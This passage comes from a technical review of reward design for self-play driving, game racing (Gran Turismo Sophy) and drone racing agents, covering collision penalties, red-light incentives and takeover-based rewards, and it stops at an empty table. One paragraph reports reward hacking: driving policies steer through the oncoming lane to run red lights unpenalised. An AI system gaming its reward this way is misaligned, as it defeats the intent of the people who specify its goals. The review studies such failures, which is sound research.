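The cautious driver gets more reward for staying parked than for crashing, while the reverse is true for the reckless driver. Even the cautious setting is lenient, because a driver that completes one route for every two crashes breaks even. Yet with these weights, the trained policy had an accident only about once in 3 million km.

The break-even rate matters most for an agent that cannot avoid crashing. A skilled agent can usually avoid a crash by giving up a little time, so the value of that time matters more. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 for each 0.3-second step, so a one-second delay reduces later rewards by 0.33%. With four goals ahead, the delay loses about 0.013 points. A collision subtracts 4 points, so a car should accept at most a 0.3% risk of one to save that second. The corresponding figure for CaRL was 8.5%, because its discount factor of 0.99 applies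 ten times a second.

The amount of training also helps, because it supplies enough crashes to learn from. Gigaflow simulates 7.2 million km of driving an hour. Even at one accident per 3 million km, it would record two or three an hour, and the reckless drivers add many more. The algorithm then discards the steps that turned out much as expected, about 80% of the total, and learns from the rest. Without this filter, the policy failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time.

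### Detecting a collision

Gigaflow represents every road user as a rectangle. During each step, the simulator traces the path of each car's corners relative to the other car. It records a collision if any of these lines crosses the other car's rectangle, but does not simulate the impact. Checking only for overlapping rectangles at the end of each step would miss some crashes. Two cars approaching each other at 20 m/s each close a gap of 12 m in 0.3 seconds, so they could pass through each other between checks.

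The simulator decides whether a car has left the road by checking the car's centre and corners against a map made of four-sided pieces. The map files contained gaps between neighbouring lanes, some less than a millimetre wide, and a car with one corner in a gap counted as off the road.

Such errors hardly matter while a policy drives badly. Suppose a bug causes one false crash per million km. If the policy has a real crash every 1,000 km, about 0.1% of recorded crashes are false. Once it has a real crash only every 3 million km, three out of four recorded crashes are false. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that extremely rare bugs came to dominate their accident counts in this way.

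False crashes also harm training, because they penalise good driving. The filter probably makes this worse, since it keeps the steps with unexpected outcomes. The team watched videos of accidents, separated coding errors from driving errors, fixed the bugs and trained again. They repeated this many times, and each round improved both the training and the benchmark scores. To handle the gaps in the map, they now count any point within 15 cm of the road as on it.

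### How long a red light can last

A discounted reward makes an agent impatient. Let V be the value of everything beyond a red light if the car crosses now, and w the car's stop-line weight. Running the light is worth V − w. Waiting n steps for green is worth 0.999ⁿ × V. Running it therefore scores higher when

w < V × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

Each goal is worth 1, so V is about 1 if a single goal lies just beyond the light, and nearly 4 if three waypoints and a destination follow closely. The table shows the waiting time at which the two choices have equal value, leaving out cross traffic and the small per-second terms.

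| Stop-line weight | One goal ahead | Four goals ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 s | 8 s |
| 0.5 | 208 s | 40 s |
| 1 | never | 86 s |

A car with four goals ahead and an average weight of 0.5 does better to run any light that will stay red for more than 40 seconds. Even a car with the highest weight does better to run the light than to wait 90 seconds.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues solved this by limiting red lights to ten seconds in training. A ten-second wait reduces later rewards by only 3.3%, so a car with four goals ahead does better to wait if its weight is above 0.13. This is true of 87% of the cars, and the rest add to the number of reckless drivers.

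They also switch off the time penalty while a car is stationary. At the published weights this makes almost no difference. Over ten seconds the penalty would total 0.00025, while discounting reduces the value of each goal ahead by about 0.033. A stationary car also earns nothing from the speed term, which is a hundred times as large as the time penalty.

The trained cars also waited at red lights in the benchmarks that lasted much longer than those in training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute this to the policy being reactive. The network has no memory, and its inputs include the state of the light but apparently not how long it has been red. After a minute, its inputs are much the same as after five seconds, so it keeps waiting. A network with memory might be less reliable, because a minute-long wait would be unlike anything in its training.

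The penalty also depends on where the simulator puts the stop line. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained drivers with a similar reward on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, and tested them in CARLA. They inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their policies. In about 84%, the car had crossed the line before the light turned red, which counts as a violation in CARLA but did not in training. In the other 16%, the car used the oncoming lane to drive around the line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. This is reward hacking, because a car could run the red light this way without a penalty. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, although as far as Sisask and colleagues know, its lights and penalty worked in much the same way.

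### What the accident figures count

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving, or over 3 million km, between incidents, which they define as any collision or departure from the road. They measured this inside Gigaflow, where the trained policy drove all 50 cars in each world at its cautious setting. The cars made 15 decisions a second instead of about three, their controls worked without the random errors of training, and each car's inputs made it appear 10 cm larger on every side.

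The figure therefore describes how safely careful copies of one driver share the road in good conditions. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. Police reports leave out minor collisions, but American drivers also have to deal with reckless people and work out what they are seeing.

In nuPlan and in Waymax, another simulator that uses recorded traffic, the policy drove among road users it did not control. The researchers examined every collision:

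| Benchmark | Scenarios | Collisions | Causes, as the researchers judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 1,118 | 15 | 9 bad starting positions or sensor noise, 4 pedestrians who did not react to the car, 2 others breaking traffic-light rules |
| Waymax | 44,097 | 187 | 104 unavoidable moves by other vehicles, 78 scenes that began with a collision, 5 avoidable and the policy's fault |

The collision rate depends heavily on these judgments. The Waymax scenarios last eight seconds each and total 98 hours. Over that time there was one collision every 31 minutes on average, or one every 20 hours if only the five avoidable ones are counted.

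The team that trained the policy also decided who was at fault, but it released videos of every case so that others could check. Many of the exclusions look reasonable. In Waymax, the recorded human drivers "collide" in 0.61% of scenarios, more often than Gigaflow's policy does. Real drivers crash far less often than once in every 160 eight-second clips, so most of these collisions must come from faults in the data or the simulated traffic.

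Fault is harder to determine in the nuPlan results. Under the benchmark's own automatic rule for fault, Gigaflow scored 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. That corresponds to about 18 at-fault collisions in 1,118 scenarios, roughly the total number of collisions, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blamed the policy for none of them. It can also be unclear whether a collision was avoidable. For example, the researchers excuse the car if a pedestrian walked into it during an evasive manoeuvre, but the car might not have needed to swerve or brake suddenly if it had slowed down earlier.

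### TerraZero and its added hazards

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, July 2026) presents a similar system from the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition. Its reward keeps most of Gigaflow's terms. A goal is still worth 1, and the weights for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and reversing have the same ranges. But running a red light subtracts 3 + 0.1 × speed for every car, and a stop-line violation subtracts 5. The speed term grows with speed, and the time term is now a tiny bonus for surviving.

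TerraZero's discount factor is 0.99 for each 0.1-second step, so a reward loses half its value in seven seconds, compared with about three and a half minutes in Gigaflow. With Gigaflow's average stop-line weight of 0.5, a car with TerraZero's discount factor would earn more by running a ten-second red light than by waiting, because waiting would reduce the value of a goal just beyond the light by 0.63. TerraZero's larger penalty of 3 prevents this. Even if the car reached a new goal every ten seconds, all its future goals together would be worth only about 1.6 after discounting. Running the light can never gain more than that, so the penalty is large enough however long the light stays red.

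Wu and colleagues also added hazards that self-play does not produce. Skilled copies rarely crash, so they rarely encounter wrecks to drive around. TerraZero puts groups of wrecked vehicles in the road, closes lanes with cones and stationary workers, scatters debris, and has pedestrians cross both at crossings and elsewhere. It also includes cars that follow fixed rules, partly so that the policy cannot rely on all other cars driving as it does.

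The table compares planners on nuPlan with reactive traffic. All scores are out of 100, and the time-to-collision score is higher when the car avoids close calls.

| Planner | Overall | No at-fault collisions | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | 94.2 | 99.0 | 95.6 | 92.9 |
| Gigaflow | 93.8 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 93.6 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 92.1 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 90.3 |
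| CaRL | 90.6 | 97.1 | 92.3 | 91.3 |
| Recorded human driver | 82.1 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 99.3 |

The human recording does badly because it cannot react when the simulated traffic behaves differently from the original traffic. TerraZero's lead over Gigaflow in at-fault collisions is about seven scenarios in 1,118. Wu and colleagues also chose the weights they gave their policy separately for each benchmark.

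InterPlan is a benchmark of rarer situations, such as construction zones, accident sites and people crossing unexpectedly. On its 80 standard scenarios, TerraZero scored 70.9 and the next best planner scored 63.7. On a larger set of 335 scenarios, TerraZero scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 93.4 for time to collision. At-fault collisions were therefore several times as common as in ordinary scenes, even though the policy had been trained on similar hazards. Wu and colleagues attribute the high overall score to that training. This is plausible, but they report no training run without the hazards.

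### What the copies learn from each other

Self-play may not be essential for these results. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy that controlled one car during training with versions that also controlled up to ten vehicles around it. The best self-play version did about as well as the single-car policy across six tests, despite receiving twice as many training updates.

Self-play provides practice at recovering from dangerous positions. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a simulated car starts close to the edge of the road. A policy trained by self-play slows down and steers back, while one trained to imitate human driving drifts off the road. Cars often end up in such positions during self-play, but recordings of good drivers rarely include them.

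A policy can learn to avoid other cars without learning the traffic rules. One of the Tartu policies trained on 57 years of simulated driving and hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy did. But it scored 29 on a CARLA benchmark where Gigaflow's scored 93, largely because of violations at red lights and stop signs. Most of the red-light violations were of a kind that CARLA counts but the policy's training did not.

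Sisask and colleagues deliberately left out a penalty for ignoring stop signs, because their map did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. They watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The cars had mostly learned to give way, which prevents collisions, but the reward did not train them to stop at an empty junction.

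Self-play can also produce driving conventions that work well but are alien to people, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. For example, if every copy gives way to whichever car is approaching faster, the copies may never collide with one another. But a human driver who expects the car on the main road to go first could still crash into one of them, and a low accident rate among copies would not reveal this problem.

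### On real roads

There seems to be no published road test of a driving policy trained by self-play alone. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, and Wu and colleagues leave tests on real vehicles to future work. The Tartu team plans to use its policies in a real car but has not yet done so. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues have released an open-source system, described in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, that they say matches the benchmark results of Gigaflow and TerraZero. Other groups can now use it to study the method without building their own simulator.

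Self-play has come closer to practical use in trucks. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the company uses self-play traffic to help train SuperDrive, its driving system for trucks. SuperDrive also draws on more than 11 million km of human driving, and a separate safety layer checks its planned paths for collisions before the truck follows one. PlusAI gives no road-test results for the self-play training. Even if the whole system had a good safety record, the contribution of self-play would be unclear, because the human data and the safety layer could account for much of that record.

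## Racing cars and drones that must not hit each other

A collision penalty is much harder to set for racing than for ordinary traffic. A car in traffic loses little by keeping its distance, but racing drivers have to pass within inches of one another, and one who avoids all risk of contact has to yield at every corner.

In an invented example, a pass earns 10 points, and diving inside a rival at a corner causes contact one time in five. If the penalty for contact is below 50, the agent scores higher by diving, which amounts to ramming. If a rival dives inside the agent, the agent can hold its line, with a 30% chance of contact, or move over and lose 10 points. It scores higher by moving over if the penalty is above about 33. No single penalty stops the agent from ramming and also lets it hold its line.

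A penalty that depends on fault would discourage the dive without making the agent move over. If every contact subtracts 20 points and a contact the agent caused subtracts another 40, the dive loses 12 points on average and earns 10. An agent that holds its line loses 6 points on average, less than it would lose by moving over. However, a contact signal only shows that two cars touched, not which car caused the contact.

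### Gran Turismo Sophy

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, when they trained Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that races in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Sophy receives the exact positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby cars. It chooses its steering and its throttle or brake ten times a second.

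Human judges, called stewards, review contacts in the races and decide who deserves a penalty. They accept light accidental contact and consider context, such as how the contact affected the other car. The game sends the agent a signal when contact occurs, but the signal doesn't show whether the contact deserved a penalty.

The reward is a weighted sum of the terms below. The researchers tuned the weights by hand for each track.

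| Term | Value at each step, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | metres gained along the centre line, or 0 while off the course |
| Off course | −(time off the course) × speed² |
| Wall | −(time touching a wall) × speed² |
| Tyre slip | a penalty that grows as the tyres slide sideways |
| Passing | metres gained on each nearby rival, negative for metres lost |
| Any contact | −1 if the car touches another |
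| Rear-end contact | −(difference in velocity)² for each car touched that is further ahead |
| Unsporting contact | −1 for contact that stewards would probably not accept |

The reward formula differed slightly on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, where cars exceed 300 km/h. The off-course penalty there used speed rather than speed squared, and the formula had no tyre-slip term. Only this track had the penalty for unsporting contact.

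Without the passing term, an agent behind a fast car learned to follow it and collect reward for progress without risking a crash. The term rewards the agent for gaining ground on rivals from 40 m ahead to 20 m behind and subtracts an equal amount when it loses that ground, so two cars that keep swapping places earn nothing extra. But knocking a rival off the track can earn the same bonus as a clean pass, because the rival falls behind either way, so the contact penalties have to outweigh that bonus.

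### Guessing who was at fault

The three contact terms approximate fault from positions and speeds. This is how they apply to some typical contacts when copies of Sophy control both cars:

| Contact | Any-contact penalty | Rear-end penalty | Unsporting penalty (Sarthe only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car runs into another on a straight | both | car behind | car behind |
| One car swerves into another on a straight | both | whichever is further back | the car that swerved |
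| Two cars touch side by side in a curve | both | whichever is further back | both |
| One car runs into another in a curve | both | car behind | car behind |

The rear-end formula uses only position along the centre line to determine which car is behind, so if a car half a metre ahead swerves into its neighbour, the neighbour gets the rear-end penalty. This penalty is proportional to the square of the velocity difference, so it is small when the two cars have nearly the same velocity, and a 10 m/s difference brings four times the penalty of a 5 m/s difference.

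Wurman and colleagues also tried to model blame more accurately, but stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. The article does not explain why, but one likely reason is that an agent that is not penalised for contacts blamed on others has no reason to avoid them. The final reward therefore penalised every contact, whoever caused it, and added the other two terms for contact that was probably unacceptable. Gigaflow's collision penalty also ignores fault.

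On the Sarthe track, raising the penalty for any contact made the agent very timid, so the researchers added the penalty for unsporting contact there to discourage bad contact without making the agent timid.

### One defeat and one victory

Peter Wurman told Digital Trends that two weeks before Sophy's first match against human drivers, the team found that the agent was too aggressive. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy Five Years On* describes a week, probably in this period, when the team redesigned the reward parameters, trained new agents and tested them.

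On 2 July 2021, four copies of Sophy raced against four of the world's best Gran Turismo players. The humans won 86 points to 70. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, the researchers say that Sophy had been timid around other cars, and once slowed down and moved over to let a human pass. The late correction may have gone too far. They say Sophy was also poor at starts and could not use its speed to catch a car 50 to 70 m ahead.

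For the rematch, the team changed the practice scenarios, used a larger network and better training opponents, and made small changes to the inputs and rewards. On 21 October, Sophy won by 104 to 52. Because the team made these changes together, nobody can say how much the reward changes contributed.

Sophy still made forbidden contact. In the last race, on Sarthe, the stewards gave Sophy two penalties for excessive contact and the human drivers one penalty and two warnings. The researchers had tried many reward variations for Sarthe's crowded start before using a separate policy for the first 2,100 m. Even so, the leading Sophy collided with a human driver at the first chicane (a tight series of bends), slid off and fell to last place, but recovered to win the race.

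The team used policy selection as well as the reward to control Sophy's behaviour. Training produced thousands of saved policies that differed slightly in skill. The team filtered them by lap times and collisions, and a committee picked the best-behaved and most competitive ones to race against test drivers.

### Rewards written by a language model

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used AI models for much of the reward design. They described the goal as "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". A language model, GPT-4o, turned this into ten reward functions, and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared video and driving data from each pair of agents and picked the best one. One of the researchers watched this agent and wrote comments, which GPT-4o used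 to write the next ten reward functions. Each run had four rounds.

They evaluated the final agents by racing them on one track against 19 cars driven by the game's built-in AI. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars, and no more time off the course, than the worst of five Sophy agents. The table covers ten runs of each method.

| Method | Valid agents | Better average place than Sophy |
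|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 3 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 | 1 |
| Full system, with AI comments instead of human ones | 3 | 1 |

The best agent from the full system finished 243 m behind the leader on average, compared with 318 m for Sophy. But without a person's comments, most runs produced agents that broke the limits on contact or on leaving the course.

Contact time is a crude measure of sportsmanship because it is the same for the car that causes a contact and the car it hits, and a hard shove may last less time than a gentle rub. The built-in cars are also easier to race than people. An agent can therefore pass this test and still be too aggressive for human opponents.

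Every one of the 200 generated rewards had a term for avoiding collisions, and 59% had one for overtaking cleanly, which closes the loophole in Sophy's passing bonus. Setting the weights was harder. In one test, Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights of a poor reward until its scores matched those of a successful one almost perfectly. The retrained agent finished in better places than before but collided more. *A small remaining difference between two rewards can evidently matter a great deal for safety.*

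The Sophy agents in this comparison had a newer reward that again included an estimate of fault. It subtracted a constant for every contact, and also subtracted the square of the velocity difference if Sophy's car was at fault under a complex rule.

### Racing drones

In a video game, a car can slide off the track and rejoin the race. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, took the problem to real quadrotors, small drones with four propellers, which a collision can destroy. Their drones weigh 220 grams and fly three laps through seven gates on a 75 m track, reaching speeds above 22 m/s. They learned entirely in simulation, with this reward at each step:

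reward = progress − 0.005 × turning rate − proximity + 0.01 × rank

Progress is the number of metres by which the drone gets closer to the next gate. In a four-drone race, rank is 1 for the leader, 0.75 for the second drone, 0.5 for the third and 0.25 for the last. The proximity penalty applies when another drone is less than 20 cm away:

proximity = (0.01 × speed + 1) × exp(−7 × (distance − 0.1) / 0.1)

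Here distance is measured in metres, and a distance of 0.1 m counts as a collision. An average lap takes about five seconds, at a speed of about 15 m/s. At that speed, with 50 decisions a second, a drone earns about 0.3 points for progress at each step.

| Distance to the other drone | Proximity penalty per step at 15 m/s |
|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.001 |
| 15 cm | 0.03 |
| 12 cm | 0.28 |
| 10 cm | 1.15 |

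The penalty cancels the progress reward only within about 2 cm of contact. A drone closing on another at 5 m/s covers the last 10 cm in a single step, so the penalty gives very little warning.

Colliding with another drone subtracts only about 1.15 points at this speed, as much as the drone earns in four steps. But 90% of these collisions also end the episode. With a discount factor of 0.985, future progress is worth about 20 points, so the drone loses far more from missing the rest of the race than from the penalty. CaRL's reward worked similarly.

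Rank matters much less, since holding first place instead of second is worth about 0.17 points after discounting. On these figures, a drone should accept a crash risk of at most about 0.9% to gain first place, unless passing also lets it fly faster. Both drones in a collision lose reward, regardless of fault.

### Why practising alone is not enough

Geles and colleagues compared their method with policies that had learned to fly the track alone. When four copies of such a policy raced one another, there was an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate. A larger collision penalty would not have helped. The expected return of a policy π is

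return(π) = R(π) − C × K(π)

where R is the reward from everything except collisions with other drones, C is the penalty for such a collision, and K is the average number of them in training. With no other drones in the simulator, K is zero for every policy. C then has no effect on the return or on any update, whether it is 1 or a million. These policies also had no inputs for the positions of other drones, so they could not have reacted to one.

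The same is true of situations that never come up in training. Wurman and colleagues found that Sophy could not prepare for humans by racing only against copies of itself, because humans may brake slightly earlier for a difficult corner. Suppose a human 3 m ahead brakes 0.2 seconds before Sophy does, and both cars slow down by 15 m/s every second. Once both are braking, Sophy is 3 m/s faster and hits the human's car about a second later, unless it can brake harder. If copies always brake at the same point, Sophy never learns from the rear-end penalty to leave room for a car that brakes earlier.

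Agents can also become too used to particular partners. Geles and colleagues trained groups of four policies together, and each group learned to avoid collisions almost perfectly by taking different lines around the track. When each policy raced copies of itself, race completion fell to about 60%. (Completion is the average share of the race a drone flies before crashing.)

The main method, league play, varies the opponents. In 75% of cases, they are earlier versions of the learning policy, mostly recent ones. Otherwise they come from a fixed pool of 20 policies, four trained alone and 16 trained in groups. The policies trained alone provide practice against fast drones that never give way. At the start of training, the learner can't see opponents and can fly through them, so that it first learns to fly the track.

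### How many races are behind the halving

Geles and colleagues report that policies trained through league play had half as many collisions as policies trained alone. This result comes from simulation, since no solo-trained drone took part in the physical races.

The clearest figures come from races between copies of the same policy, with one to eight drones. The average crash rate was 77.99% for solo training and 23.30% for league play, a relative drop of about 70%. For each number of drones, the paper tested four policies per method in 64 races each, which makes 2,048 races per method if it tested every number from one to eight. It reports crash rates but not the number of collisions, and the rates include crashes into gates and walls.

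Racing against copies of themselves is especially hard for solo policies, because they all choose the same line. A separate simulated tournament of 64,000 four-drone races mixed policies from different training methods. Solo policies won most often but failed to finish most of their races. League-play policies had the highest completion rate and averaged 4.96 seconds per lap, compared with 4.93 for solo policies.

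### The reward or the opponents?

The best evidence on the effect of training opponents comes from comparing league play with a version that practised only against its own earlier policies, apparently with the same reward. In the tournament, league play completed more of its races and flew faster laps, 4.96 seconds against 5.06. However, the field included solo-trained and group-trained policies, and only league play had practised against those kinds. When each policy raced copies of itself, both methods completed about 90% of races with four drones. League play did better in larger fields, but its completion rate still fell to 56% with eight drones.

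There is less evidence on the effect of the reward. Geles and colleagues varied the number that multiplies speed in the proximity formula, which also scales the speed part of the collision penalty. Higher values made the drones safer but slower. But with this number at zero, the formula would still subtract up to 1 point per step, and they report no test without the proximity term. The network's design also mattered. When they removed the part that processes information about a varying number of opponents, the drones crashed into gates more often than into each other.

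Wurman and colleagues ran ten seven-lap team races with each version of Sophy and found that good behaviour depended on both the contact penalties and the practice opponents. Sophy became notably more aggressive when they removed some or all of the penalties but kept the same opponents. It also became too aggressive when they kept the penalties but had it practise only against the game's built-in cars. Practising against an aggressive opponent made it less competitive. Removing the penalties probably had a larger effect than changing the opponents, because the chart for the penalty test goes up to 120 questionable collisions and the one for opponents goes up to 50.

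### Races against a champion

Geles and colleagues also raced their drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss drone racing champion. They ran nine races with Schaepper and, judging by the number of flights, nine between autonomous drones alone.

| Race | Number of races | Completion, autonomous drones | Completion, Schaepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two autonomous drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Three autonomous drones | 3 | 100% | – |
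| Four autonomous drones | 3 | 90.87% | – |
| One autonomous drone and Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53.33% |
| Three autonomous drones and Schaepper | 4 | 91.67% | 58.33% |

In the nine races with Schaepper, an autonomous drone touched his once, during a one-on-one race, and still finished. Geles and colleagues do not say who caused the contact. In one of the four-drone races, two autonomous drones collided with each other, which let Schaepper finish second. Nine races are too few to give a reliable collision rate.

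Schaepper completed every solo time trial but crashed often in races, usually by hitting a gate or losing control while trying to catch up. Geles and colleagues conclude that people take more risks under competitive pressure and that their policy does not. The reward may explain part of this difference, because an autonomous drone in last place gains very little reward from moving up, while Schaepper was trying to win. The autonomous drones also received every competitor's position from a 42-camera tracking system, while Schaepper saw only the view from his own drone's camera.

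## Learning to drive without a crash penalty

An agent learns from a collision penalty only by colliding, which is too dangerous to allow with a real car around people. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that come before a collision, such as a human safety driver taking over the controls or an AI model's score for images of the traffic. These signals replace the penalty, whereas a constraint on collision risk adds a limit alongside the reward.

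### Reward until the driver takes over

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a real car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy with one camera on its roof, to stay in its lane on a 250 m stretch of private road. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed. An episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car went faster than 10 km/h. The driver then put the car back in the middle of the lane before the next episode. Without discounting, the return is proportional to the distance the car covers before the episode ends.

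The algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), trains two networks. The actor turns the camera image, speed and steering angle into a steering command and a target speed. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the discounted return after taking action a in situation s. Training moves the critic's estimate toward

r + 0.9 × Q(s′, a′), or r alone if the episode has just ended

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the actor's choice there. It then adjusts the actor toward actions that the critic rates more highly. Random noise added to the commands makes the car try different things. Kendall and colleagues had to choose this noise carefully, because it also made the ride less comfortable for the safety driver.

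A takeover lowers the estimate by removing the second term, even if the car doesn't crash. A car at a steady 2.8 m/s has a Q of 28 on a safe stretch, about 11 if a takeover is five steps away, and 2.8 if the takeover is immediate.

| Policy | Training episodes | Distance driven in training | Training time | Takeovers in the 250 m test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
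| Learned from raw images | 35 | 299 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 196 m | 15 min | 0 |

The best version used another network to compress each image into a short list of numbers. It learned to drive the whole road after driving less than the road's length in training. But Kendall and colleagues report only the best result for each method, so the table does not show how often training worked this well.

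### What a takeover measures

The signal measures the driver's judgment of danger, so it depends on how cautious the driver is. If one driver takes over when the car comes within 50 cm of the verge and another waits until 10 cm, the first driver's car will learn to keep further from the edge, even though the road and the formula are the same. Caution may help, since Kendall and colleagues found in a simulator that ending episodes conservatively led to a better policy.

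Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to the car's mistakes, such as making way for another road user. Kendall and colleagues gave the driver an "undo" command for these cases, which deleted the episode and restored the networks to their earlier state. Without it, the car would have lost reward despite driving correctly.

The discount factor of 0.9 gives very little weight to events more than a few steps ahead. If the car chose ten actions a second, as a diagram in the article suggests, a takeover three seconds away counted only 4% as much as an immediate one. This short horizon is enough for staying in a lane at walking or jogging pace, because a bad turn of the wheel leads to a takeover almost at once.

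Kendall and colleagues point out two further limits. The car might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as a right turn across traffic in Britain, because these lead to more takeovers. The signal also becomes rarer as the car improves. At 50 km/h, a car that needs one takeover per 1,000 km would drive for 20 hours between signals.

### Training on takeovers since then

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) removed the speed reward and gave −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. The driver's correction does not have to be good. Slamming on the brakes just before a collision is not the best way to drive, but the takeover still marks the preceding situation as one to avoid.

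The agent then has to learn almost entirely from the timing of the takeovers. In one test, simulated experts of different skill helped a simulated robot hand turn a pen. Some experts usually stepped in when their own action would have been clearly better than the robot's, and others stepped in at random. The table gives the robot's final score, where 100 matches a reference expert.

| Expert's own score | Informed takeovers | Random takeovers | Imitating the expert's corrections |
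|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| About 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

The robot did far better than a weak expert when takeovers were informed, but its score fell by more than half when they were random. A person who can recognise bad driving can therefore be useful without being a good driver, though a distracted or nervous one is a problem. This formula also gives a parked car the highest possible return unless the driver takes over because it isn't moving.

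Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, also use what the driver does after taking over. Their algorithm assigns a value of +1 to the human's action and −1 to the action it replaced, then spreads these values to earlier situations through the critic. They trained a small driverless vehicle this way on campus roads at Tianjin University, among pedestrians, bicycles and cars. Training took 100,000 steps at ten a second, or a little under three hours, though Li and colleagues report about two. After 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete its training route without help, and it later drove a second route. They do not report how many collisions or near misses occurred on the real roads.

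They do count collisions in simulation. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with a penalty of 5 for a collision, had about 7,400 collisions over a million steps at best. Their method had 32 over 50,000 steps. Much of that gap comes from the shorter training, but the rate per step was still about 12 times lower. The human drove for about 30% of the 50,000 steps. In tests, the learned policy reached its destination 83% of the time, compared with 77% for the best ordinary method and 97% for the human.

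The newest work, *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), addresses drivers' bad timing. The researchers collected 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Some drivers had reacted too late, and others had taken over when the car's plan was reasonable. For the six seconds before each takeover, the researchers generated alternative paths, including the driver's correction shifted 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. A network trained on the logs scored these paths, and the best one replaced the recorded path if it scored clearly higher. The driving model then learned to imitate the resulting paths, so this is supervised learning with improved labels rather than reinforcement learning.

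The original model passed 70.9% of 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers, a model that imitated the recorded driving passed 75.3%, and the new model passed 81.6%. Imitation alone made the car slightly worse at handling vehicles that cut in. The other traffic in these scenes followed its recorded path whatever the car did, so the test does not show how people would react to the earlier manoeuvres.

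Other researchers are trying to automate the timing of interventions. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) calculates whether a collision-free way out still exists before triggering a correction. Correcting too early keeps the network in training from experiencing the critical situation, while correcting too late may leave no room to recover. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to take over from a robot, with a human as backup.

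### Turning an image into a reward

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text. CLIP, a widely used one, learned from a huge number of captioned images. It converts images and sentences into vectors, which are lists of numbers, all of the same length. Training made the vectors of matching images and captions point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well a sentence fits an image.

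This gives a reward without any formula for distance or speed. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, compare a view of the traffic from above with two fixed sentences:

score = 0.5 × fit("The road is clear with no car accidents") − 0.5 × fit("Two cars have collided with each other on the road")

For example, if the fits were 0.26 and 0.20, the score would be 0.03. Both sentences matter because, as *DriveMind* (2025) points out, a reward with no description of the bad outcome may favour unsafe scenes that partly match the good one.

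CLIP's scores are a rough guide to driving. *Found-RL* (2026) notes that they are noisy, depend on how complex the image is, and barely reflect continuous quantities such as throttle position. A single image also doesn't show whether a pedestrian at the kerb is waiting or about to step out.

### When the slow model comes in

Huang and colleagues use a larger model, Qwen3-VL, for situations like this. It uses several recent camera frames to select one of ten descriptions, such as "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". CLIP then measures how well this description fits the current camera image, and a good fit lowers the score.

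Qwen3-VL is too slow to run on every frame, so it runs only when a fast object detector finds a person, bicycle, motorcycle or one of eight kinds of animal. In four sample recordings, this happened in 11% to 66% of frames. When Huang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL on every frame, the car's success rate fell from 57% to 30%, though they trained that version only once. They suggest that the model reported nonexistent hazards on empty roads and that the extra computation delayed the rewards.

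The detector can also make mistakes. A smaller version overlooked a distant pedestrian and mistook a fire hydrant for a person. The ten descriptions include a construction zone and an obstacle on the road, but neither is on the list of triggers, so the large model may never run and choose them. In that case, the reward depends only on the two fixed sentences.

The two scores are added and rescaled to a number R between 0 and 1, which sets a desired speed of R times the maximum. The reward at each step is:

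reward = speed factor × lane factor × heading factor × steadiness factor

Each factor ranges from 0 to 1. The speed factor is 1 − |actual speed − desired speed| / maximum speed. A collision replaces the reward for that step with a large penalty.

As an example, suppose the maximum is 30 km/h. A score of 0.03 on a clear road gives R = 0.43 under the published scaling, and a desired speed of 13 km/h. If a crossing pedestrian lowers the score to −0.03, R becomes 0.23 and the desired speed 7 km/h. With the other factors at 1, the rewards are:

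| Scene | Driving at 13 km/h | Driving at 7 km/h | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
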